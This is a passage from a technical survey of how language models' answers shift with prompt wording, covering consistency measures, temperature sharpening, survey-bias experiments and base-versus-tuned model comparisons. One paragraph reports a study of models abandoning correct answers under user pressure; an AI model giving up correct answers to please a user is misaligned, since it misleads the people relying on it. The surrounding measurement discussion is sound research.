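A model can also be consistent because it declines to answer. In the factual test by Faghih and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B each answered about 1% of the original questions correctly. Llama's results conflicted across wordings on 4% of questions, and Qwen's on 47%. But on a subset of the same questions, Llama did not attempt an answer 95% of the time, so its consistency is a poor measure of how well it understands rewordings.

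Elazar and colleagues treat consistency and correctness as separate goals, which is reasonable as long as researchers report both. Elazar and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording. In the invented table, the model does this for one question in six, though it answers four of the six correctly under at least one wording. A low share can result from missing knowledge as well as from sensitivity to wording, so it cannot replace a measure of agreement.

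Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa correct for chance by subtracting the agreement expected from how often each answer occurs. When a model strongly favours one answer, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. Suppose a model answers yes to 97 of 100 questions under each of two wordings, and its three no answers fall on different questions each time. The answers match on 94 questions, but chance alone would give 94.2 matches, so kappa is slightly negative. *Flip-Flop Consistency* leaves out kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement together with a measure of task performance.

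### How a sharper answer distribution changes the measures

Log-odds make it easier to see when sharpening hides or exaggerates a model's sensitivity to wording. The log-odds for an answer with probability p, log[p/(1 − p)], are zero at 50% and positive above it. With two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to T multiplies the log-odds by 1/T, so a temperature of 0.2 multiplies them by 5 and a temperature of 0.05 by 20.

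For one of the two questions in the table, A is the more likely option under both wordings. For the other, the two options are almost equally likely, and the wording changes which one is more likely. The last column gives ψ, the POSIX sensitivity for one request, assuming the model always responds with its more likely option.

| Log-odds for A under the two wordings | Multiplied by | Probabilities of A | Gap in probability | ψ |
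|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.599 and 0.550 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 0.881 and 0.731 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 8 and 4 | 20 | 0.9997 and 0.982 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 | 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 5 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 2 and −2 | 20 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 0.76 | 2.00 |

On the question where the model prefers A, sharpening first widens the gap between the probabilities of A under the two wordings, then almost closes it as both approach 1. On the nearly tied question, sharpening pushes one probability towards 0 and the other towards 1. In both cases, the more likely answer under each wording stays the same, so sharpening does not affect item-level agreement based on the most likely answer.

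Suppose the rows with a multiplier of 1 describe a base model and the rows with a multiplier of 20 describe its tuned version. The tuned model is less sensitive on questions of the first kind and much more sensitive on nearly tied questions, whether sensitivity is measured by the gap in probability or by POSIX. The gap in log-odds is 20 times larger for the tuned model on both kinds of question, while the most likely answers do not differ between the models. Researchers could report a decrease, an increase or no change in sensitivity, although tuning has only multiplied every preference by 20.

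The result for a whole test depends on its mix of questions. With these numbers, the tuned model has the larger average gap in probability if more than about 4% of the questions are nearly tied.

Sharpening also affects agreement when researchers sample answers at random instead of taking the most likely one. If they sampled one answer under each wording of the first question, the answers would match 51% of the time for the base model and 98% for the tuned model. Wording causes almost none of the base model's disagreement. Two answers to the same wording would also match only about 51% of the time, and this same-wording disagreement is another form of the noise floor.

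The number of nearly tied questions matters in real tests too. Yu and colleagues took the questions that six models had answered correctly and sorted them by the margin between the two most likely answers. When they removed apostrophes or accents or added typos, correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that answers questions about medical images. The study used entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. When a question whose answer changed under paraphrase was compared with one whose answer did not, the first had the higher entropy about 82% of the time.

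Other measures based on probabilities have the same weakness as POSIX. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared answer distributions across paraphrases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence was below 0.15 for some base models and above 1.0 for the instruction-tuned Dolly models, which the paper interprets as greater sensitivity to paraphrasing. But on the nearly tied question in the table, sharpening alone raises this divergence from 0.005 to 1.5, so a difference of this size could come from sharpness.

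In practice, the choice of measure can also change which of two models appears more stable. With the heavier edits by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B lost 0.7 points of accuracy and the smaller Qwen3-14B lost 1.3. But the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, which rises as a model gives that answer less probability, went up by 0.023 for the larger model and 0.018 for the smaller one. These differences are small, and sharpness need not be the cause.

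### Matching the sharpness of two models

Researchers can reduce the problem by raising the tuned model's temperature until its answer distributions have the same average entropy as the base model's, and then calculating the gaps in probability. In the example, a temperature of 20 undoes the sharpening exactly.

Researchers can also choose each model's temperature so that its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) did this for a model trained with RLHF. The model's confidence initially matched its accuracy poorly, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

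Both methods assume that tuning multiplied all the log-odds by about the same number. Two findings support this assumption. A single temperature worked on three tests, and Yu and colleagues found similar temperatures when they fitted clean and altered questions separately. However, their alterations were spelling changes, and paraphrases might behave differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

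Other evidence suggests that tuning does more than rescale. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model effectively has at each step. Tuned models had two to five times fewer than their base models overall, but up to ten times fewer at the start of a response, where the number could drop from 12 to 1.2. A temperature that matches the models at the start may therefore fail to match them later. Ansari's finding that tuned models often had a different favourite number from their base models is even harder to explain by rescaling, because changing the temperature cannot change which option ranks first.

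Matching entropy also assumes that the tuned model's extra confidence is unjustified. If tuning made the model better at recognising correct answers, its distributions should be sharper, and flattening them would remove part of a real improvement. Matching confidence to accuracy lets a more accurate model keep sharper distributions, but it requires known correct answers, so it does not work for opinion questions.

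### Reporting log-odds beside answers

Reporting log-odds together with the answers shows whether an answer was stable because the wording had little effect or because the model's preference was strong enough to outweigh a larger effect. Unlike probabilities, log-odds do not compress differences near 0% and 100%.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses this scale in a study of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure from the user. Across four wordings of the same social pressure, the rate at which models gave in ranged from 25.5% to 43.1%. Across all kinds of pressure, the standard deviation between paraphrases was 0.45 on the log-odds scale. A shift of that size would raise a rate of 50% to 61%, but a rate of 90% to only 93%.

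Log-odds still grow when a distribution becomes sharper, so comparing the raw shifts would make the tuned model in the earlier example look 20 times as sensitive. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the shift by another quantity on the same scale. For example, they can divide the standard deviation of the log-odds across wordings by their standard deviation across questions. Multiplying all the log-odds by 20 leaves this ratio unchanged. *Talked Out of the Truth* makes a similar comparison and finds that the kind of pressure caused 2.1 times as much variation as the paraphrase.

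This ratio can fall even if rewording shifts the log-odds as much as before. If tuning makes a model separate true statements from false ones more clearly, the variation across questions will increase and the ratio will fall. Rewording will then change fewer answers, but whether that counts as a reduction in sensitivity depends on the purpose of the study.

The log-probability of the correct answer is not a safe substitute for log-odds. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines sensitivity as the difference in this log-probability between two prompts. In the version of the first example where the log-odds are 8 and 4, this difference is 0.02 if A is correct and 3.98 if B is correct. The same change in the model's preferences would therefore count about 200 times as much on a question the model gets wrong.

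Liu and Chu also analysed raw logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. In most models, templates explained more of the variation in logits than questions did. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so part of the variation caused by templates may have no effect on the answers. Log-odds avoid this problem because they depend only on the difference between two options' logits.

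Calculating log-odds requires the model's probabilities or many sampled answers. If all 50 sampled answers are yes, the estimated log-odds are infinite, and the researcher has to choose a correction. More fundamentally, log-odds show that a rewording changed the model's preference, but not whether it affected the model's understanding of the question or its ability to solve it. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, measure correctness instead of confidence because low confidence may reflect a failure of either.

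### Comparing models at equal accuracy

High accuracy limits how much a model's results can vary between wordings. If a model scores 98% under each of two wordings, it gets at least 96% of the questions right both times. This ceiling effect can make a tuned model look more consistent only because it answers more questions correctly.

The accuracy spread has a similar limit near chance, known as a floor effect. A model that guesses among four options will score about 25% on a long test under every wording, so its accuracy spread will be small even if most of its individual answers change from one wording to another.

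Srikanth and colleagues work out the limits for a measure they call paraphrastic consistency, the probability that a model is either right on two paraphrases of a problem or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

where E means the average over problems. A model with overall accuracy A has the lowest possible consistency, A² + (1 − A)², when θ is the same for every problem. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.68 to 1. At 95%, it cannot fall below 0.905.

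They also calculate the proportion of the variation in correctness that comes from paraphrasing:

PVAP = E[θ(1 − θ)] / [A(1 − A)]

The share of variation in correctness that comes from wording is 0 if wording has no effect and 1 if the problems do not differ in difficulty, so that all the variation comes from wording. Suppose a base model and its tuned version both have a consistency of 0.905, but the base model is 80% accurate and the tuned model is 95% accurate. Paraphrasing accounts for 30% of the variation in the base model but all of it in the tuned model, because 0.905 is the lowest consistency possible at 95% accuracy.

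Comparing two models by PVAP assumes that the problems vary in difficulty by the same amount for both. If tuning teaches a model to solve hard problems it used to fail, the differences between problems shrink, and paraphrasing accounts for a larger share of the remaining variance. PVAP is also imprecise when accuracy is near 100%, because a few errors then determine both its numerator and its denominator.

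Researchers can instead choose questions on which the two models are equally accurate, for example by giving harder questions to the better model. This assumes that the harder questions aren't more sensitive to rewording for other reasons, such as being longer. Using only questions that both models answer correctly avoids that assumption but introduces a selection effect. Suppose a model answers each question correctly in a random half of its wordings. If researchers keep only the questions it got right in their original wording, its accuracy will be 100% on the originals and about 50% on the paraphrases, even though the original wordings were no better than the others. Researchers can prevent this artificial drop by selecting questions with one set of wordings and measuring sensitivity with another.

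Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large gave consistent answers to 65.2% of pairs of paraphrases when at least one paraphrase produced the correct answer, and to 48.1% when none did. If tuning increases the share of facts a model can recall, its overall consistency may rise even if its consistency within each group stays the same. Comparing models at equal accuracy removes most of that increase. This is appropriate for testing whether tuning made the model less sensitive to wording, but not for estimating how often a user will get conflicting answers.

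## Survey wording experiments run on language models

Researchers have repeated several classic survey experiments with language models as the respondents. In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested three base models and their tuned versions this way. The later experiments described below cover newer models but no base models, so only the 2023 experiment tests whether tuning made a difference.

### The 2023 experiment

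Tjuatja and colleagues took questions from the American Trends Panel, an opinion survey that the Pew Research Center runs in the United States. They changed the questions in five ways that shift people's answers:

- Agreement (176 pairs): a choice between two statements becomes a request to agree with one of them. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree whatever the statement acquiescence.
- Allow/forbid (40 pairs): the reworded question asks about forbidding something instead of allowing it, or the reverse.
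- Answer order (271 pairs): the list of options runs the other way.
- "Don't know" (126 pairs): the list gains a "don't know" option.
- Middle option (126 pairs): the scale gains or loses a middle option.

Another 1,839 pairs differed only in typos, which brought the total to 2,578. One kind of typo replaced random letters, another swapped two letters inside each longer word, and the third scrambled every letter of longer words except the first and last. Research on reading suggests that people cope well with such errors, so typos should not change answers. However, Tjuatja and colleagues did not test the misspelt questions on people, and some are hard to read, such as one asking whether citizens "sluhod be aewolld to piolt derons".

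The three base models came from Meta's Llama 2 family and had 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each had a chat version with instruction tuning and RLHF. The other three models were Solar (an instruction-tuned version of the largest base model) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each wording, the researchers sampled single tokens at temperature 1 until they had 50 valid answers, meaning letters matching one of the options.

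One agreement pair shows how the scoring works. The original question asked whether the United States was (A) more united or (B) more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The reworded version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now" and offered (A) yes and (B) no. A tendency to agree would raise the share of A, so the change score is

Δ = share of A in the reworded version − share of A in the original

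If a model chose A 10 times out of 50 for the original and 16 times for the reworded version, the score would be 32% − 20% = 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged the scores over all pairs of one type and used a t-test to check whether the average differed from zero.

### Smaller effects of rewording, larger effects of typos

The table gives the average change scores, in percentage points, for the three pairs of Llama 2 models. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction people's answers usually do.

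| Change | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat | 70B base | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1.9 | 1.1 | −11.9 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| Allow/forbid | −60.4 | −7.1 | −55.1 | −7.3 | −42.2 | 4.0 |
| Answer order | 24.9 | −9.8 | 45.8 | −9.3 | 5.1 | −0.5 |
| "Don't know" | 4.3 | −1.3 | 4.1 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Middle option | 1.1 | 20.1 | −3.5 | 21.3 | 12.2 | 26.5 |

The chat model had a smaller average change than its base model in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The average change differed significantly from zero in 14 of 15 comparisons for the base models, but only 7 of 15 for the chat models. The main exception was the middle option, which affected every chat model more than its base model.

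Typos produced the opposite result. Tjuatja and colleagues report that typos significantly affected both models of a pair in 27 settings (combinations of question set and typo type). The chat model's answers shifted more in 21 of these, and its effects were 68% larger on average. These figures come from the 2024 published version.

The full results in the published paper don't quite match its summary. In 20 settings, the effect was significant on both models in a pair, and it was larger on the chat model in 17 of them. All 20 settings come from the 7B and 13B pairs.

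The published averages also suggest that the models in these two pairs did not always answer the same misspelt questions. With 50 answers per wording, each question's score is a multiple of 2 points, so an average over 50 questions must be a multiple of 0.04. The base models' averages on misspelt questions are all multiples of 0.04, except on the allow/forbid questions, of which there were only 40. The averages for the two smaller chat models instead fit the full sets of 126, 176 and 271 questions.

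The finding still holds where the questions do seem to match. On the allow/forbid questions, typos shifted the answers of the two smaller chat models 1.8 to 4.1 times as much as those of their base models. The two 70B models also appear to have answered equal numbers of misspelt questions. Across all settings, the average size of the typo effect was 5.2 points for the 70B chat model and 2.2 for its base model, though few of the individual effects were significant. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the 68% figure.

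Instruction tuning alone had no clear effect on Solar. Solar's answers shifted more than its base model's under three of the five bias-inducing changes and less under the other two. One model is too few to show whether instruction tuning has an effect in general. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the differences between base and chat models to RLHF, but the chat models were also instruction-tuned, on different data from Solar's.

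### Why the smaller effects are not simply robustness

The chat models did worse on the test with typos. Typos don't change what the user wants, so this is the test where tuning should have helped most if it had taught the models to respond to what a user intends.

The bias-inducing changes are a less clear test because some alter the meaning. In one allow/forbid pair, the original question asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit if citizens fail to meet some requirements. The reworded version asks whether voting is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". Someone who regards voting as a right but would bar people convicted of electoral fraud could reasonably say no to both. The agreement pairs have a different problem, which Braun (2025) points out in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*: it is not always clear whether "yes" to a negative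 question such as "Wouldn't you agree...?" means agreement.

The averages can also be small because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. For the agreement pairs, the standard deviation of the changes across questions, calculated from the average and its p-value, was about 11 points in the 7B base model and 33 points in its chat version, even though the average change fell from 1.9 points to 1.1. With 50 answers per wording, sampling noise alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 10 points. Chance could therefore explain nearly all the variation in the base model, but only a small part of it in the chat model.

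The allow/forbid pairs show the same pattern. The standard deviations for the three chat models, from smallest to largest, were about 49, 47 and 42 points. The wording change in a typical allow/forbid question therefore shifted the 70B chat model's answers by roughly 42 points in one direction or the other, as much as its base model's answers shifted on average. The chat model's shifts nearly cancelled out across questions, while the base model's were mostly in the same direction. Response bias, the regular shift in one direction, fell after tuning. Wording sensitivity on individual questions fell much less, if at all, and it rose in the 7B model on the agreement pairs.

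The base models' large allow/forbid scores may reflect a preference for answering A or "yes" rather than a reaction to the verb. In these pairs, the same view corresponds to B ("no") in the original and A ("yes") in the reworded version, and the score is the share of B in the original minus the share of A in the reworded version. A model that chose A 80% of the time whatever the question would score 20 − 80 = −60, almost exactly the 7B base model's score. In the agreement pairs, the matching answers are both A, so the same preference would cancel out, and the base models' scores there were much smaller. If this explanation is right, tuning mainly weakened this preference.

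Another weakness of the comparison is that the base models seldom gave a valid answer. To collect 50 valid answers, the researchers had to sample about 7,000 tokens from the 7B base model but only about 200 from the 70B chat model. Less than 1% of the 7B base model's tokens were usable letters, and its scores describe only those.

### Uncertainty and sharpness

People who are confident of their opinions are less affected by wording. Tjuatja and colleagues checked whether the same holds for models, using normalised entropy as the measure of uncertainty:

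H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i, and n is the number of options. H is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 when it chooses all options equally often. With two options, an 80/20 split gives 0.72. The researchers then correlated each question's entropy with the size of its change score. A positive correlation would mean that the model's answers, like people's, changed more on questions where it was less certain.

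No consistent relationship appeared across the nine models. The 70B chat model resembled people most, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.47 for four of the five changes. The two smaller chat models had only negative correlations, most of them weak. On allow/forbid questions, the base models had strong negative correlations of −0.74, −0.74 and −0.63, so their answers tended to shift more where entropy was lower. A preference for the letter A would produce this pattern, because the more probability a model puts on A, the lower its entropy and the larger its allow/forbid score.

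Sharper answer distributions could explain part of the difference between base and chat models. The earlier calculations showed that sharpening turns a small shift on a nearly tied question into a large one, which would increase both the typo effects and the variation between questions. Results from the 70B pair fit this explanation, since in 10 of its 12 typo tests the changes varied more across questions in the chat model than in the base model, on average about twice as much.

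However, sharpening cannot explain the fall in the allow/forbid scores. If a base model chooses A 80% of the time, sharpening pushes that share towards 100% and the score towards −100, but the chat models' scores were close to zero. Tuning must therefore have changed which answers the models chose most often, as well as how often they chose them.

The entropy analysis cannot separate these two changes, because it compares different questions within one model. Log-odds could separate them, but fifty sampled letters per wording are too few to estimate log-odds when a model nearly always gives the same letter.

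### Paraphrases and answer order in newer models

Later survey experiments mostly leave out base models because these models are poor at answering in a set format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests only instruction-tuned models for this reason. These experiments therefore show which wording effects remain in tuned models, but not what tuning changed. Several of them also have the same measurement problems.

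In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They made ten kinds of change to the questions and answer options, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and reversed options. Each model answered every version 25 times, which gave 167,400 answers. The researchers called a model fully robust on a question if its answers to the changed and original versions had exactly the same distribution.

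Rupprecht and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B was fully robust to a paraphrase on 66% of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 55% and Llama 3.2 1B on 2%. Reversing the answer options as well lowered these figures to 44%, 24% and 0%. They conclude that larger models are generally more robust.

Their measure depends heavily on how concentrated a model's answers are, though. If a model chooses each of two options half the time regardless of wording, two batches of 25 answers to the same wording will have identical distributions only 11% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B spread its answers widely even when the wording stayed the same, so it would have scored badly even if wording had no effect on it. Gemini 1.5 Pro almost always repeated its answer to each unchanged ten-point question. The experiment had no second batch of answers to the original wording from which to measure how much the distributions differ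 by chance.

A model with a sharp answer distribution can still score poorly on this measure. Yi-1.5-6B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI, also gave nearly the same answer every time on ten-point questions, yet it was fully robust on only 29% of paraphrased questions. Sampling noise can explain little of this low score. It may be partly due to refusals and unusable answers, which rose from 7% to 36% of the model's responses when the questions were paraphrased.

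Tjuatja and colleagues found that chat models responded strongly to a middle option, and the same pattern appeared here. On questions with four or five options, all nine models gave average answers 0.16 to 0.53 scale points closer to the centre of the scale when it had a middle option.

All nine models also chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% in Llama 3.2 1B to more than 2,000% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama 3.1 8B figure is partly due to how the lists were arranged. "Don't know" came last in the original order and first in the reversed one, and the model's refusals and unusable answers fell from 19% to 2% when the order was reversed. A preference for the last option would produce this drop, but the drop also means that the option in first place started from a very low count.

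Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measured the effect of option order using 193 World Values Survey questions. They reversed the options for half of the 500 answers to each question, matched the answers by meaning, and converted each one to a number between 0 and 1. The averages for the two orders differed by about 0.20, which is most of the distance between adjacent options on a five-point scale.

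Williams and colleagues compared a model that played members of ten demographic groups with versions trained further on Reddit posts by members of those groups. The order effect was a shift of 0.17 to 0.23 for the role-playing model and 0.13 to 0.30 for the versions with further training. The researchers suggest that the effect comes from the "base model" that both share, Phi-3-mini-Instruct. That model was already instruction-tuned, so the result shows that a large order effect can exist after tuning but not whether tuning made it smaller.

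### Yes/no questions

Braun tested for acquiescence using questions with known answers about legal texts. In the neutral form, for example, a model chose whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". The other four forms were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?" Five tuned models answered about 7,600 questions in each of the five forms, in English, German or Polish.

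Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish. For English, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "Void", in the neutral version. This comparison is misleading for the "disagree" questions, where "no" corresponds to "Valid". Someone who thinks the clause is valid should answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

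The next table matches the answers by meaning instead. It gives the share of English answers that rejected the first option, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | Neutral | "Is this...?" | "Do you agree...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
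| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Every model rejected the first option more often in every yes/no version than in the neutral one. Braun's paper rules out a tendency to disagree with a statement, although the result looks like one.

In a comparison of the last two columns, most of the models lean towards "yes". A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so "yes" should make up half its answers across the two versions. It made up 60% to 65% in four of the models and 49% in GPT-4o. The same answers can therefore suggest a bias towards "no", towards disagreement or towards "yes", depending on which two versions a researcher compares.

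Braun found that changing "Do you agree" to "Don't you agree" raised the share of "yes" answers by 4 to 8 points in all five models. Part of the agreement effect that Tjuatja and colleagues measured in their 2023 experiment may therefore have come from their use of "Wouldn't you agree".

### Separating the verdict from the word and its position

A "yes" answer is a verdict, a word and often the first option on the list, and a model may be drawn to any of the three. Huang varied them separately in questions about moral dilemmas. The first step was to ask both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, with "yes" listed first in half the questions and "no" in the other half. For each order of the options, the bias is

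d = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

A consistent model scores 0. A model that always says yes scores +1, and one that always says no scores −1. Two simple averages then separate the pull of the word from the pull of its position:

word = (d when yes is first + d when no is first) / 2

position = (d when yes is first − d when no is first) / 2

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. This score combines a strong bias toward the word "no" (−0.70) with a smaller bias toward the last option (−0.21), which implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first.

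This step cannot separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative verdict, so Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict. Any preference that remains after averaging over labels and positions is for the affirmative verdict itself. For example, a model may tend to say that it approves when asked whether it approves, and that it opposes when asked whether it opposes. Of the effects in these experiments, this is the closest to acquiescence in people.

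OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, had the largest preference for the affirmative verdict, at +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58). Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference was close to zero. On the ordinary yes/no comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero, possibly because a bias against the word "yes" cancelled out its preference for the affirmative verdict. An ordinary test that only reverses the question would therefore not have detected this model's largest bias.

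Huang's method also addresses the problem of sharpness. It first estimates a model's stance on each dilemma, θ, from numerical ratings that involve no yes/no answer. It then fits the probabilities of endorsing an action under two opposite forms of a question:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

The function σ converts log-odds to a probability. The parameter m is how far the form of the question shifts the model, and s is how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. When s is small, a slight change in stance can change the answers sharply.

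Sharpening lowers s, which can narrow or widen the gap between the two probabilities while m stays the same.

Fitting both parameters to a base model and its tuned version would show whether tuning had reduced m or only s. Huang tested only tuned models, and the method would be hard to extend to base models because it needs consistent numerical ratings, which a base model may not give. The estimates of m and s also depend mainly on dilemmas where the model is close to undecided, and a set of 18 dilemmas may contain few of those.

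## Comparisons of released base models with their tuned versions

Developers often release a base model together with a tuned version, so researchers can compare the two without training any models. Two studies from 2024 did this and reached opposite conclusions. Fierro and colleagues found that tuned models were more consistent in almost all cases, while Chatterjee and colleagues found that they were often more sensitive to wording. The studies used different measures, rewordings and tasks, and their results mostly agree where their tests were most alike.

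### Ten tuned versions of one base model

Fierro and colleagues compared Meta's base model LLaMA-7B with ten tuned versions, which one research group had trained in the same way on different instruction datasets. The smallest dataset had about 15,000 examples written by employees of a software company, and the largest had 210,000 that ChatGPT generated in conversation with itself. None of the ten was trained with RLHF, so this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of instruction tuning.

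One test used MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, history and law. The researchers tried three instructions before the questions, including "Answer to the best of your abilities the following multiple choice questions". The spread in accuracy across the three instructions was 1.6 points for the base model and between 0.2 and 1.1 points for the tuned models.

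The kind of instruction data made little difference to this result. A model trained on older machine-learning tasks rewritten with many hand-made templates had the same spread, 0.3 points, as one trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. If varied templates were the main reason for the drop, the first model should have had a smaller spread.

A test of factual knowledge gave mixed results. It used Elazar and colleagues' paraphrases to measure how often a model's most likely answer stayed the same. The base model scored 81.9% and the tuned models between 80.5% and 84.8%. Fierro and colleagues counted a difference only if it was larger than 1.4 points, the standard deviation of the base model's score across three prompts. By that rule, six tuned models were more consistent than the base model and four were no different.

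The third test covered classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. After a paraphrase, predictions stayed the same 84.7% of the time for LLaMA-7B and 84.8% to 89.4% for the tuned models. When the input was negated, so that the prediction should change, it changed 42.3% of the time for LLaMA-7B and 42.8% to 51.9% for the tuned models. On average, then, the tuned models did not become stable by ignoring meaning. However, the researchers trained every model on each task before testing it, so LLaMA-7B was no longer a base model. The result shows that earlier instruction tuning has a lasting benefit, but it does not show how a base model responds to wording.

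Two other families gave conflicting results. Google's tuned model Flan-T5-XL had a spread of 0.3 points, compared with 2.1 for its base model, and a factual consistency of 80.1%, compared with 75.5%. Tuning did not help Falcon-7B, whose spread stayed at 3.8 points and whose factual consistency fell from 76.2% to 72.2%, possibly because the prompts did not suit it.

### Four pairs measured with POSIX

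Chatterjee and colleagues tested four pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tuned models had been through instruction tuning and further training on human preferences. The researchers used MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset, and limited the open-ended responses to 30 tokens. For each request, they made 20 versions with typos, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases written by GPT-3.5.

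The table gives the POSIX score of each base model, then its tuned version. POSIX is an average change in log-probability per token, so a score of 0.25 means the probability typically changes by a factor of 1.3 per token, and a score of 0.66 means a factor of 1.9.

| Task and change | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, typos | 0.083 → 0.082 | 0.086 → 0.087 | 0.065 → 0.105 | 0.197 → 0.527 |
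| MMLU, templates | 1.120 → 0.809 | 1.106 → 1.048 | 1.222 → 1.464 | 1.672 → 1.499 |
| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.160 → 0.135 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.189 → 0.831 |
| Open-ended, typos | 0.146 → 0.246 | 0.123 → 0.184 | 0.180 → 0.195 | 0.355 → 0.646 |
| Open-ended, templates | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.369 → 0.192 |
| Open-ended, paraphrases | 0.252 → 0.660 | 0.249 → 0.413 | 0.242 → 0.296 | 0.281 → 0.633 |

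The tuned model was more sensitive in 15 of the 24 comparisons, less sensitive in eight and equal in one.

Chatterjee and colleagues summarise these results as showing that tuned models are generally less sensitive to template changes on MMLU but tend to be more sensitive otherwise, especially on open-ended requests. Their figures don't fully support this. When the template of an open-ended request changed, three of the tuned models were less sensitive than their base models and the fourth was equally sensitive. Llama 2's chat version was also slightly less sensitive to paraphrases on MMLU.

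Tuning did not reduce sensitivity to templates on every task either. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, template changes affected three of the four tuned models more than their base models. Llama 2's sensitivity score rose from 0.729 to 0.989. Mistral's fell from 0.966 to 0.542, although on MMLU it was the only family that tuning had made more sensitive to templates.

With 5,000 open-ended requests, sampling error is very small; the standard error of the paraphrase score for Llama 2's chat version is about 0.005. The small number of models is a bigger limitation. If tuning were equally likely to raise or lower sensitivity in each family, all four pairs would move in the same direction one time in eight. A fifth pair, Llama 2 13B, gave results close to those of the smaller Llama 2 models on open-ended requests, but models from the same family are not independent evidence.

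### Why the two studies disagree

On a test as long as MMLU, the accuracy spread can be small even if most answers change. If a model with 43% accuracy got a new random set of questions right under each instruction, its spread over three instructions would average only about 0.7 points. Nine of the ten tuned LLaMA models had a spread of 0.7 points or less. Their small spreads therefore show that no instruction was much better than another, but not that the models gave the same answers under each. POSIX does detect changes on individual questions, but it can also rise because tuning has sharpened a model's answer distribution.

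The type of rewording also matters. Both studies changed the text around MMLU questions, one by rewriting the instruction and the other by altering the template. All ten tuned LLaMA models and three of the four tuned models in the POSIX study were less sensitive to these changes than their base versions. This makes sense because a model that only predicts text can use such details as evidence of what comes next.

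Paraphrases reword the request itself, and some change its meaning. In Chatterjee and colleagues' data, the paraphrases of "How much do you know about Buddhism?" include "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" A short yes answers the first paraphrase, while the second invites a summary. A model that follows instructions closely should respond differently to the two, and POSIX counts that difference as sensitivity.

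Open-ended tasks make this problem worse because POSIX also counts harmless differences in the wording of responses. With paraphrased prompts on MMLU, where the answer is a letter, the scores of three families changed by less than 0.03 in either direction. But OLMo's score rose from 0.189 to 0.831, so response length is not the whole explanation.

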